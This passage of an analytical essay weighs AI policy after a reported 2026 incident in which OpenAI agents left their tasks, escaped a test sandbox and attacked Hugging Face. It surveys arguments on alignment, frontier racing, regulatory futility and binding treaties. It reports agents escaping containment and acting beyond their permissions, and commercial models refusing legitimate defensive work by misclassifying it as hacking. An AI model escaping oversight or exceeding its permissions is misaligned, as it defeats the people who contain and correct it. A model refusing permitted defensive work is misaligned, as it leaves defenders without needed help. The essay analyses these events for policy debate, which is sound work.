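The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of this in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), but he denies that it clears the models. He lists the mitigating factors, including the missing guardrails and a possibly botched test environment. He then compares the models to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the whole world into paperclips. That AI also does only what it was told, and Alexander says misalignment was always going to work like that.

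If alignment means pursuing what developers or users intend, Alexander is right, since nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The more useful question is how hard the fault is to fix. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions during long tasks. It describes the incident as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), replies that these factors caused one another and will occur together again. He thinks the new training is necessary but mostly addresses symptoms.

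### A badly built test

Another possible explanation is poor engineering, which Anthropic at first blamed for its own cases before withdrawing much of that view. A commentator who posts as StellaAthena says that either OpenAI or Anthropic could have built an air-gapped system, with no physical connection to outside networks, and claims to have warned both companies about their test security. Mowshowitz quotes StellaAthena's estimate that a private copy of the code-sharing site GitHub and a moderately sized internal network would probably be enough for the vast majority of such tests, including tests of web skills.

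If that is right, the dilemma of the useless AI does not excuse the breaches, because the developers could have obtained their scores without an outside connection. Mowshowitz grants that an air gap would have made the attack much harder. He objects that companies will not accept the cost and inconvenience and that people will keep making mistakes, but this is a judgement about how companies behave when the choice is theirs.

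An OpenAI researcher known as roon similarly noted that the incidents happened even though the companies employ some of the world's most worried safety researchers. Yudkowsky answered that he would have had an advanced AI check the sandbox before putting a more advanced one inside. Roon replied that Yudkowsky would have to hire teams and use outside contractors like everyone else, and that something would sometimes go wrong. Drake Thomas of Anthropic thought that spending ten years only on carrying out staff's existing safety ideas, with little regard for cost, would make such incidents far rarer. His answer suggests that haste was part of the problem.

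The breaches required both a model that would leave its task and a way out of the test environment. Better isolation would have stopped them, but it would do little for products that developers connect to the internet on purpose. Better aligned models would help in both tests and products, which is a good reason to treat the alignment failure as the more important one.

Someone who wants aligned AI because containment fails can still support restriction. Carl Feynman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the right response was to make an AI that understands why escaping is bad, and to stop if nobody can. A commentator called Utah Teapot drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that laws such as a ban on open-source AI would do nothing because the root of the problem is training models to be tools. Utah Teapot wanted models that can object to what people ask of them. An argument against law in general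 would also have to show that law cannot make companies train their models differently or stop.

### The case for staying at the frontier

The developers' strategic argument is clearest in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic loosened some of its promises in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company turned some of its unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic kept other commitments unconditional, including a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons.

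PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the reasoning in Anthropic's policy. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

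The argument's premises are that powerful AI will arrive soon, that one company's abstention would hardly delay it, that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and that a careful company will stay more careful than whoever would take its place.

Anthropic has since moved towards restriction, with conditions. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Lotz (2026) reported a second essay at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze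 that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

Many of the developers' employees want something similar. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The journalist Shakeel Hashim reads it as an attempt to solve a coordination problem, in which each company might stop if the others did but sees no point in stopping alone. These developers therefore no longer offer alignment as a substitute for every restriction, but they reject restrictions that bind only them.

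### What one company's exit would change

In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander gives a number for the second premise. He thinks removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%, and only if the company kept its researchers and computing power out of its rivals' hands. More likely, the researchers would change jobs and the cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project might then gain researchers and computing power and go faster, while the most safety-conscious company lost its influence and became a warning to others about listening to pessimists.

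He would rather such a company announce that it will slow down if its competitors do, and lobby the government and the public for a coordinated slowdown. It could also work out the details of an agreement, develop technology to verify compliance, and take seriously any promise to merge with and assist a rival.

Alexander's reasons are sensible, but he guessed his figure rather than calculating it. It measures only speed, so it cannot show that staying makes AI safer. He also assumes a complete exit, but companies can pause or delay work without quitting, so a weak case for quitting does not justify refusing every delay. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, delayed its Astra model, but it did not leave the frontier.

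### Whether careful companies fed the race

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that people worried about AI did much to create the race they now describe as unstoppable. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended a conference on AI safety months before they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the safety movement, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and the founders of Anthropic cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI to start a competitor. Landau-Taylor adds that the movement's conferences helped these companies recruit. He says he asked two of its leaders in 2013 whether their campaign might speed up AI, and both agreed that it might.

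This history shows that safety advocates helped to start the leading companies, but not how much later AI would have come without them. Defenders could use Alexander's reasoning to argue that if one company would change little by leaving, it also changed little by entering. That argument is stronger for 2026 than for 2010, when few people were trying to build such systems and each new project mattered more. It may be true today that someone else will build AI anyway, partly because people acted on that belief earlier.

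Critics also doubt that a careful company will stay careful. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly abandoning safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. It argues for treating Anthropic as an ordinary company racing to build more capable AI. Anthropic's policy change in February gives this worry some support, because the company loosened promises on the grounds that competitors were moving ahead, which is also the reason it gives for staying in the field.

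Mowshowitz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google some credit, because he expects the incidents would have been far worse if other companies had been leading. But that is a prediction about a situation that did not occur, and he also faults OpenAI and Anthropic for leaving dangerous tests unsupervised.

### How this differs from a pivotal act

A pivotal act requires only one aligned AI, though a very powerful one, and if its effects last, nobody else's mistakes matter afterwards. The developers' strategy requires less of any single system, but it never reaches a point where others' mistakes stop mattering. Either most of the powerful AIs have to be aligned, including those made by careless builders, or the aligned ones have to keep holding off the rest.

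Alexander summarises plans sketched by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that make the contrast clearer. In Plan C, a leading company or country uses a lead of one to six months to do alignment research and try to convince everyone else. Some good research gets done, but it is rushed and inadequate. In Plan B, a leading country sabotages its rival's AI projects, which is closer to a pivotal act, although a government carries it out.

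Staying at the frontier avoids much of what Critch disliked about pivotal acts, since no company has to plan an attack on its competitors. Developers can also learn from small failures. But this strategy depends on what other builders do. An alignment method that is cheap and improves products might spread on its own, but careless companies have little reason to adopt an expensive one. And when builders publish their models, other people can train the alignment away.

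The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging example of an attempt to hold off unaligned AI. The company's staff first asked commercial AI models for help, but the models' safeguards misclassified the requests as hacking. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and Hugging Face's chief executive promoted the story as a success for open models. Alexander points out that GLM-5.2 analysed the logs after the attackers had got in. Mowshowitz adds that Hugging Face had not joined the programmes that give trusted defenders fuller access to the commercial models, so the case is weak evidence of how a well-prepared defender would do.

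Mowshowitz expects attackers to have the advantage even when both sides have equally good AI, because attackers can use the weakest systems on the internet to reach stronger ones. The July agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone.

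## The argument that regulation is futile

Hugging Face's trouble with commercial AI models also prompted a different argument, that limits on AI hinder defenders without stopping attackers. After the July attack, Bruce Schneier concluded in a Foreign Policy essay, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, that "all attempts at control" are futile. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, usually wants more regulation of technology companies.

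People who call AI regulation futile may mean only that restrictions on AI will not achieve their purpose, or also that governments should therefore not attempt them. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, someone might expect a treaty to fail but still want to try for one.

The futility claim is also older than the events of 2026. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists it among the opinions its author had heard, worded as "for all your efforts you'll probably just die a few years later". Pessimists such as Yudkowsky, who thought restraint only postponed disaster, held this version of the claim, which has little to do with disliking government.

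### Schneier's argument from the Hugging Face attack

Schneier's essay relies on five premises, given here in a slightly different order from his:

1. Many models could have done what OpenAI's did. Performance depends partly on the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work, and a cheap model in a good harness can match an expensive one.
2. Most controls apply in one country, while people develop AI all over the world.
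3. Most controls do not affect models that people run on their own computers.
4. Attackers and defenders need the same skills, so nobody can enable defence without also enabling attack.
5. Only global rules would work, and they feel impossible today. Even national rules in the United States would fail, because the AI companies have so much money.

He therefore dismisses limits on who may use a model, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with strong hacking skills, so that defenders can use the best ones.

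Schneier supports the first premise with two examples. Aisle, a Czech company, used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce what Anthropic's Mythos model had done in finding software flaws. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter) that he says rivals the American ones. These examples suggest that hacking skill is spreading, but they don't establish that "lots of models could have done the same thing" as OpenAI's, since finding flaws was only part of the July attack. The size of the gap between open-weight models and the best ones is also disputed. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks they are far behind the best internal models and probably falling further back.

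The third premise also applies to only some of the controls that Schneier calls futile. Someone who has downloaded a model can ignore limits on who may log in to a commercial service. But a rule that stopped the developer from training the model would leave nothing to download. Chip controls and research pauses work at that earlier stage, so to dismiss them Schneier has to argue that developers in other countries would carry on. That depends on whether governments could agree on global rules, which he doubts but discusses only briefly.

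The argument depends little on the breach of OpenAI's sandbox. Schneier had reached much the same conclusion a month earlier, in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026). In June the US government had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable model, and because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, it shut the model off for everyone. If OpenAI's sandbox had held in July, Kimi K3 would still have been free to download. The attack illustrates Schneier's point that an AI can meet a goal in ways its users never wanted, but it is direct evidence only for his narrower complaint that limits on commercial models can hamper defenders.

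His recommendation to turn to defence is also conditional, applying "in the absence of any international consensus on AI regulation". The Berkman Klein Center's notice, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), omits this condition from its subtitle, which reads "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense." In June he wrote that a ban would at best delay the problem, but that the delay might be useful if humanity spent it working out a common response. He thought no existing institution could organise one.

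Schneier considers it futile to try to keep a capability out of people's hands, but he still wants governments to regulate AI companies. Ten days after he posted the essay on his blog, he called for strong antitrust enforcement, adequate taxes on profits, and rules forcing companies to pay the environmental costs of AI in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) go further and argue for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

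### Technologies that arrive anyway

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much broader claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

They start from the idea of a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones and somebody soon makes it once those exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids,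 currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart.

They argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, and they believe AI that replaces workers will offer such gains. Their examples of failure include Catholic monarchies' attempts to limit the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. To explain why some technologies have stalled, they say that countries could limit nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

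In those three examples, a government was trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed, so they are better evidence about rules for existing AI models than about rules for systems nobody has built yet. The paper also uses hand-picked examples and does not count the restrictions that worked. It treats nuclear weapons as a failure of control because many countries built them despite international efforts, although those efforts may have kept other countries from doing so.

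Barnett and colleagues published this argument nine months before the Hugging Face attack, and it does not rely on containment. Its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. They concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for a technology with overwhelming advantages, and deny only that humanity can give it up entirely. Someone who wants ten more years to work on alignment could accept all of this. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay separately, because they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits, including medical cures that could greatly extend people's lives.

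In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies do choose among technologies. He points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they built long paved roads. The Greeks built a complex astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Drago has a commercial interest in his conclusion, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist individual people.

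These cases are evidence against the claim that the same inventions always appear in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim about overwhelming advantages, since a cart without a strong draught animal may not have offered one. Drago replies that Mechanize can always say this. If a society ignores a technology, its advantage must have been too small, and if the technology arrives late, it has still arrived. This objection is partly fair. Mechanize offers a test that can be applied in advance, which is whether a technology has a close substitute and how quickly it brings benefits. But Mechanize sets no time limit for the technology to arrive, and the length of the delay may be all that matters for regulation.

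Drago cites renewable energy as an example of successful steering. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power for years before these sources could compete with fossil fuels, which they now do. This shows that policy can help a substitute arrive sooner, though in this case nobody had to give up coal before the substitute was ready. Drago hopes that AI that makes human workers more productive can be a similar alternative to full automation, but admits he cannot guarantee it will work.

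Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago objects that people who believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. Someone can consistently want an inevitable outcome to come sooner, but if hiring engineers can speed up full automation, then withholding engineers or chips can delay it.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, accepts much of the theory but holds that regulation can still be useful even if the outcome is fixed. Its author compares AI with the end of British rule overseas. Britain was bound to lose its colonies eventually, but Canada's slow separation was very different from India's, which displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author does not want the United States to stop alone, and worries about the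 people who would die if medical progress were delayed, but does want laws aimed at a few critical risks, such as engineered plagues.

Belief in inevitability can also affect the outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely philosophical and concern how technology changes over time. It adds that people who believe the transformation is coming feel pressure to get there first. Some of the momentum that Mechanize describes may therefore come from people who share its view.

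### Koonin's case against regulating development

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, separates rules on how people use AI from rules on developing more capable AI, a distinction that the other two arguments mostly lack. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he considers rules on use feasible and notes that governments already regulate AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. He doubts that rules on development are feasible, and gives three reasons.

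The first obstacle is verification. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and vaccinating a population before an attack leaves traces. Koonin thinks inspectors have nothing comparable to check for AI. The chips are sold commercially, researchers publish their methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. From outside, a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

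His second reason is that states act in their own interest. He argues that they keep agreements when compliance demands little of them and often fail to when it demands more, as with the climate treaties. AI also brings military power, which raises the reward for cheating. Because authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly, a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

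Finally, AI is useful to many people. A government that gives up a nuclear weapons programme disappoints few voters, but one that holds back AI has to justify that to patients, farmers, teachers and software developers. Koonin doubts that any administration could hold AI back for long.

The verification argument is strongest for small systems, although the paper is about the frontier. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers, which is modest by 2026 standards. He writes that a bedroom can now be a laboratory, which is true of running or modifying a published model. But training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, and he says little about whether governments could track them. He also assumes that self-interested governments will keep seeing frontier AI mainly as a source of power. If they came to see it as a threat to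 themselves, self-interest would give them a reason to agree to limits. Koonin mentions that his Hoover colleague Niall Ferguson, who studied the history of nuclear arms control, recommends a US-Chinese détente built on limiting AI.

Koonin bases his argument on the physical differences between software and uranium and on the record of past treaties. He published it in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and does not use failed containment as evidence or as an example.

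He denies that AI governance is impossible and says that his points "are not arguments for passivity". He considers a comprehensive treaty futile and expects little from mandatory safety tests before release. But he would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body access to those records. He also favours narrow international agreements, for example on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He supports public funding for research into how AI models work internally.

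One of Koonin's objections also applies to his own plan. He warns that a developer who finds supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models, but it could do the same to escape a duty to keep records. Koonin would presumably answer that record-keeping is too small a burden to be worth fleeing. That is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on how burdensome a particular rule is, and some stricter rules might also be tolerable.

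### Deregulation as a security policy

Koonin also wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and he calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication". Others go further and argue for dropping safety rules to win a race with China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls that idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would make them safer. For deregulation to do so, it would have to produce a lasting lead, the rules would have to be slowing innovation substantially, and the extra speed would have to do more for national security than the oversight it replaced.

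Abiri's reply on the first point is the most damaging. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and sees no sense in giving up oversight for a lead that disappears so fast. This is awkward for anyone who calls regulation futile and also wants to race. If AI spreads too quickly for restrictions to work, it probably also spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Koonin says both that anyone can copy a model in seconds and that it matters enormously who is ahead. A short lead could still be decisive if AI progress became much faster, but Koonin does not argue that it will.

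Rapid spread is a problem for Abiri as well, because strict rules in one country would not keep dangerous models out of another. Some of the measures he defends avoid this problem, such as having DNA suppliers screen their orders, which can catch a dangerous order wherever the customer's AI came from.

His evidence that regulation does not slow innovation is weaker. In a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risks, 67% of participants said it streamlined their work, but companies follow that framework voluntarily. Financial start-ups raised about 15% more money after entering a "regulatory sandbox", where they test products under a regulator's supervision. He also cites 80% growth in European AI investment, which may have many causes. None of this shows how much innovation would be lost under a binding limit on frontier training, and such a limit would presumably be meant to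 slow development.

Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation leaves every country more exposed, first to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Both this argument and the claim that racing makes a country safer are forecasts.

### From "it will not work" to "do not try"

Schneier and Koonin both argue that some restrictions will fail, and both still want governments to act. Futility alone does not justify abstention. Suppose a restriction has a probability p of working, would prevent harm H if it worked, and costs C either way. It is worth attempting if p × H is greater than C. The futility claim is that p is small. But even if p is one in twenty, the restriction is worth attempting if it costs less than a twentieth of the harm it might prevent.

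Anyone who opposes regulating AI because the rules would fail also has to show that failed rules do substantial harm, and that people could bear the danger without them. The second point matters because the greater the danger, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify trying to regulate.

Some writers hold both claims. Ivo Vegter, a South African columnist, wrote in the Daily Friend in May 2026 that AI is "unregulatable" and that any attempt to regulate it would destroy the benefits that make it worth having. He was responding to a draft national AI policy that South Africa's government had withdrawn after people noticed that it contained AI-written passages and made-up information.

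Vegter argues that regulation is futile mainly because the technology cannot provide the safety a law would require. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, so the same prompt can give different answers and nobody can predict all of them. The filters that developers add work in a similar way and fail in similar ways, and he says that users have got around every one of them. He adds that people disagree too deeply about what counts as harm for any law to define it fairly.

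The argument works against a law that demands a guarantee, but few safety laws do. Road-safety rules have not ended car crashes, but most people would not call them futile, because they reduce deaths. Vegter would need to show that imperfect AI rules don't reduce harm enough to be worthwhile, and he cannot show that just by pointing out that every filter sometimes fails. His evidence also concerns chatbots that say things they should not, so it has little to do with containment. He also concedes that a good policy could attract investment and "mitigate at least some of its risks", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

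Thomas Knapp, an American libertarian, is more consistent. In The Garrison Center's *AI Regulation*, he responds to reports in May that President Trump might require national security checks on new AI models. Knapp wants no federal regulation, "none, period". He argues that if American researchers are forbidden to push AI to its limits, Chinese or Swiss researchers will do it, and if every government forbids it, people who ignore governments will. He expects those who obey to miss the benefits and be more exposed to the harms.

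Knapp starts with the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan's remark that whatever can happen will happen "if we make trials enough". Restriction could still help, because a law that reduces the number of trials makes the event less likely in any given year. Knapp is also open about his "strong aversion to regulation of anything", so he would probably oppose these rules even if he expected them to work.

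Critics reply that governments have already passed the laws that defeatists call impossible. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Koonin notes that California and New York have laws in effect that impose transparency and safety duties on developers of frontier models, and that state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures this year. China, the country most often named as the reason others cannot regulate, has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content. These laws are good evidence against the claim that legislators will never act or that companies will always buy them off. But regulation could still be futile, because a law can fail to achieve its purpose, and none of these laws stops anyone from training a more capable model.

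Abstaining would not remove the state from AI either. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (Willems, 2026) points out that courts would still apply general law to AI companies, and that fear of lawsuits would still shape what they release. Willems adds that the result might be stricter than a new statute, since Congress could use legislation to protect developers from certain claims. Schneier wants to use liability law, and TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes his view that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it. Anyone who favours abstention therefore has to say whether ordinary liability should be abolished as well.

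### What failed rules might cost

The best documented harm from restrictions is to defenders, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff used GLM-5.2 instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers "don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argued in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic research institute, that restrictions might delay determined hackers at best, and at worst would leave defenders behind.

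In this case, though, the limits that blocked Hugging Face came from AI companies, not from any law, and the companies could change them. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

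Schneier would reply that the companies limit their models because they fear a government ban, and the action against Fable in June makes that fear reasonable. Vetting also favours organisations that apply in advance, and a small company may not think to apply until an intruder is already in its network. These are good reasons to design access rules carefully, but they support abstention only if no workable vetting system is possible, and OpenAI was already running one.

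Regulation may also drive customers and developers elsewhere. Reuters journalists Soni and Singh reported fears that American safeguards could push customers towards Chinese rivals. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued on X that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do only makes the United States less competitive, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a real example, but it involves only one company and one job. Vegter notes more broadly that the United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, while Germany, the European leader, had only 529. But he does not separate the effect of European law from the effects of energy prices, available land and the size of the American technology industry, which also influence where companies build.

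Vegter also argues that regulation protects large companies, because they can afford compliance departments and start-ups cannot. This is a serious objection to rules that treat everyone alike. He claims that no framework can suit both a giant company and a person working from home, but legislators can exempt small developers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, applies only above a financial threshold, so its costs would fall on the incumbents. A ban on open-weight models, however, would help the incumbents by removing some of their cheapest competition. Sacks accuses the leading closed developers of wanting such a ban.

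Vegter's remaining objection is that companies afraid of penalties will block too much speech, and he expects journalists, historians and human rights researchers to suffer most. This objection applies to rules about what a chatbot may say, but much less to a limit on training or a duty to report incidents.

### Whether the danger is bearable

The abstention claim has the least support on this point. Schneier calls the problem "species-level" and expects AI to have terrible results as well as great ones. Koonin accepts that concern about AI is warranted. Both turn to defence because they think prevention will fail, and neither promises that defence will be enough. Vegter writes that the greater danger is governments trying to make AI safe, but he compares the drawbacks of regulation with harms such as offensive content and leaked personal data, and never considers a disaster on the scale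 Yudkowsky fears. Knapp expects both good and bad from AI at its limits and calls himself a mild optimist.

Mechanize makes the most direct case that people should welcome what is coming, though its essay does not discuss AI that its makers cannot control. One of its founders, Matthew Barnett, has been less confident even about the economic effects. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and that most people would share in the new wealth. But Barnett had also written that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AI that can do all human work might well leave them worse off.

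## The argument for binding law

Schneier concluded from the Hugging Face attack that nobody can control AI. Others concluded that nobody had required the companies to try hard enough. Competing developers had decided for themselves how well to isolate their models and which monitors to run, and no outsider could overrule them. Supporters of binding law want to take some of those decisions away from the companies. Some want inspectors inside the laboratories, and others want frontier development to stop worldwide.

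### Oversight inside the laboratories

Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, wrote *Control Failure* (2026) in the week of OpenAI's disclosure. His main lesson from the attack is that people cannot reliably control AI. He adds that the attack began during internal testing at a laboratory, with the usual safeguards switched off, a stage that almost no law covers. He argues that checking each model before release, as drug regulators do with new medicines, would be too late. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a regulator using this approach might never have examined it.

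Schneier stressed that anyone can download a capable model. Dillingham worries about the most capable and least restricted models, which exist inside a handful of companies before any product ships and can't be downloaded. A government can find those companies, so the spread of open-weight models doesn't make this kind of law futile, though the law doesn't address other dangers.

He doesn't expect the companies to solve the problem alone, because they believe they are in a race worth trillions of dollars, and resources they spend on keeping models under control can't go toward making them more capable. He describes several ways to apply outside pressure. The government could license private auditors, an idea that Dean Ball promoted before he joined OpenAI. The industry could have a self-regulatory body, as finance does, or developers could have to buy insurance at prices that depend on a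 risk audit, as nuclear operators do.

Dillingham leaves open which of these is best, but he wants a statute to require continuous monitoring. He criticizes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives circulated for discussion, for setting a baseline of two audits a year. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could ask for more but would not have to.

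The timing of the attack supports Dillingham on this point. OpenAI discovered what the agents had done less than two weeks after they got back onto the internet, so a twice-yearly audit would probably have missed everything. But OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs since May without understanding them. Outside monitors would have helped only if they understood what they saw and could order the tests to stop. Dillingham asks for real technical expertise but says little about the power to stop a test. He also wants public funding for research on controlling AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which suggests he doesn't think inspectors have the tools they need yet.

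### From the pivotal act to a treaty

Dillingham would let the race continue under supervision, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wants to end it. MIRI spent most of its history on the technical problem of alignment. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it was changing course because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and because it thought the release of ChatGPT had made people willing to seriously discuss a wider range of ideas about AI, including extinction.

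MIRI continued some technical research, but Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the organization's new top priority was public communication and policy change. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough.

Yudkowsky had already called for this in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, because he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take another thirty years. States would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should be "willing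 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

He develops the argument in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He proposes putting all the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres that operate only under international supervision. He focuses on chips because he considers everything else replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought.

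A ban in one country would fail because a superintelligence could kill people from a data centre anywhere. Yudkowsky also writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not reduce the number of deaths by 5%, but would only make everyone die slightly later.

Yudkowsky uses this reasoning against violence as well. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some opponents of regulation argued that fear of extinction naturally leads to such attacks. Yudkowsky replies that such attacks would achieve nothing, because AI development would carry on without Altman. He admits that law also rests on force, but argues that people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the force by obeying.

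### What Yudkowsky kept and what he gave up

Yudkowsky keeps most of the 2022 argument for a pivotal act in the essay. He still believes that one careless AI developer anywhere is enough to kill everyone, that one company's restraint changes little, and that the remedy has to cover the whole Earth. But he now wants states, rather than an AI developer, to apply that remedy, without waiting for an aligned AI to help them.

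Either of MIRI's two reasons could have caused this change, but Yudkowsky had more room to change his mind about governments than about alignment. In 2022 he already thought that nobody was on course to align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, so he could not have become much more pessimistic about that. He was also pessimistic about governments then, and had told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before hoping for anything on AI.

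There is a little evidence for being more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky says that when some people asked him about their proposal for a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a clause against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had any effect. This suggests that some politicians will listen, but getting rival powers to sign a treaty would be much harder.

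Another premise has changed, though it has drawn less notice. In 2022 he stressed that chips were everywhere. The treaty assumes that the chips that matter are few and expensive enough for inspectors to count, which is closer to what he had conceded to Ngo in 2021. Better algorithms are the main threat to this assumption. Lowering the cap would compensate for a while, but each cut would bring more chip owners under the law.

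This argument does not depend on the events of July, and Yudkowsky would want the same treaty even if every sandbox had contained its AI. MIRI changed its strategy two years before those events, and the essay mentions AIs breaking out of test environments only as one example of behaviour that nobody chose.

MIRI has since published a sample treaty, intended to show that a halt is possible. It also compared four ways to govern AI and concluded that every option except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so the comparison is better read as advocacy than as independent support. The draft treaty helps answer the objection that nobody knows what an agreement would contain, but getting states to sign one is harder.

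### Why aligned AI might still need law

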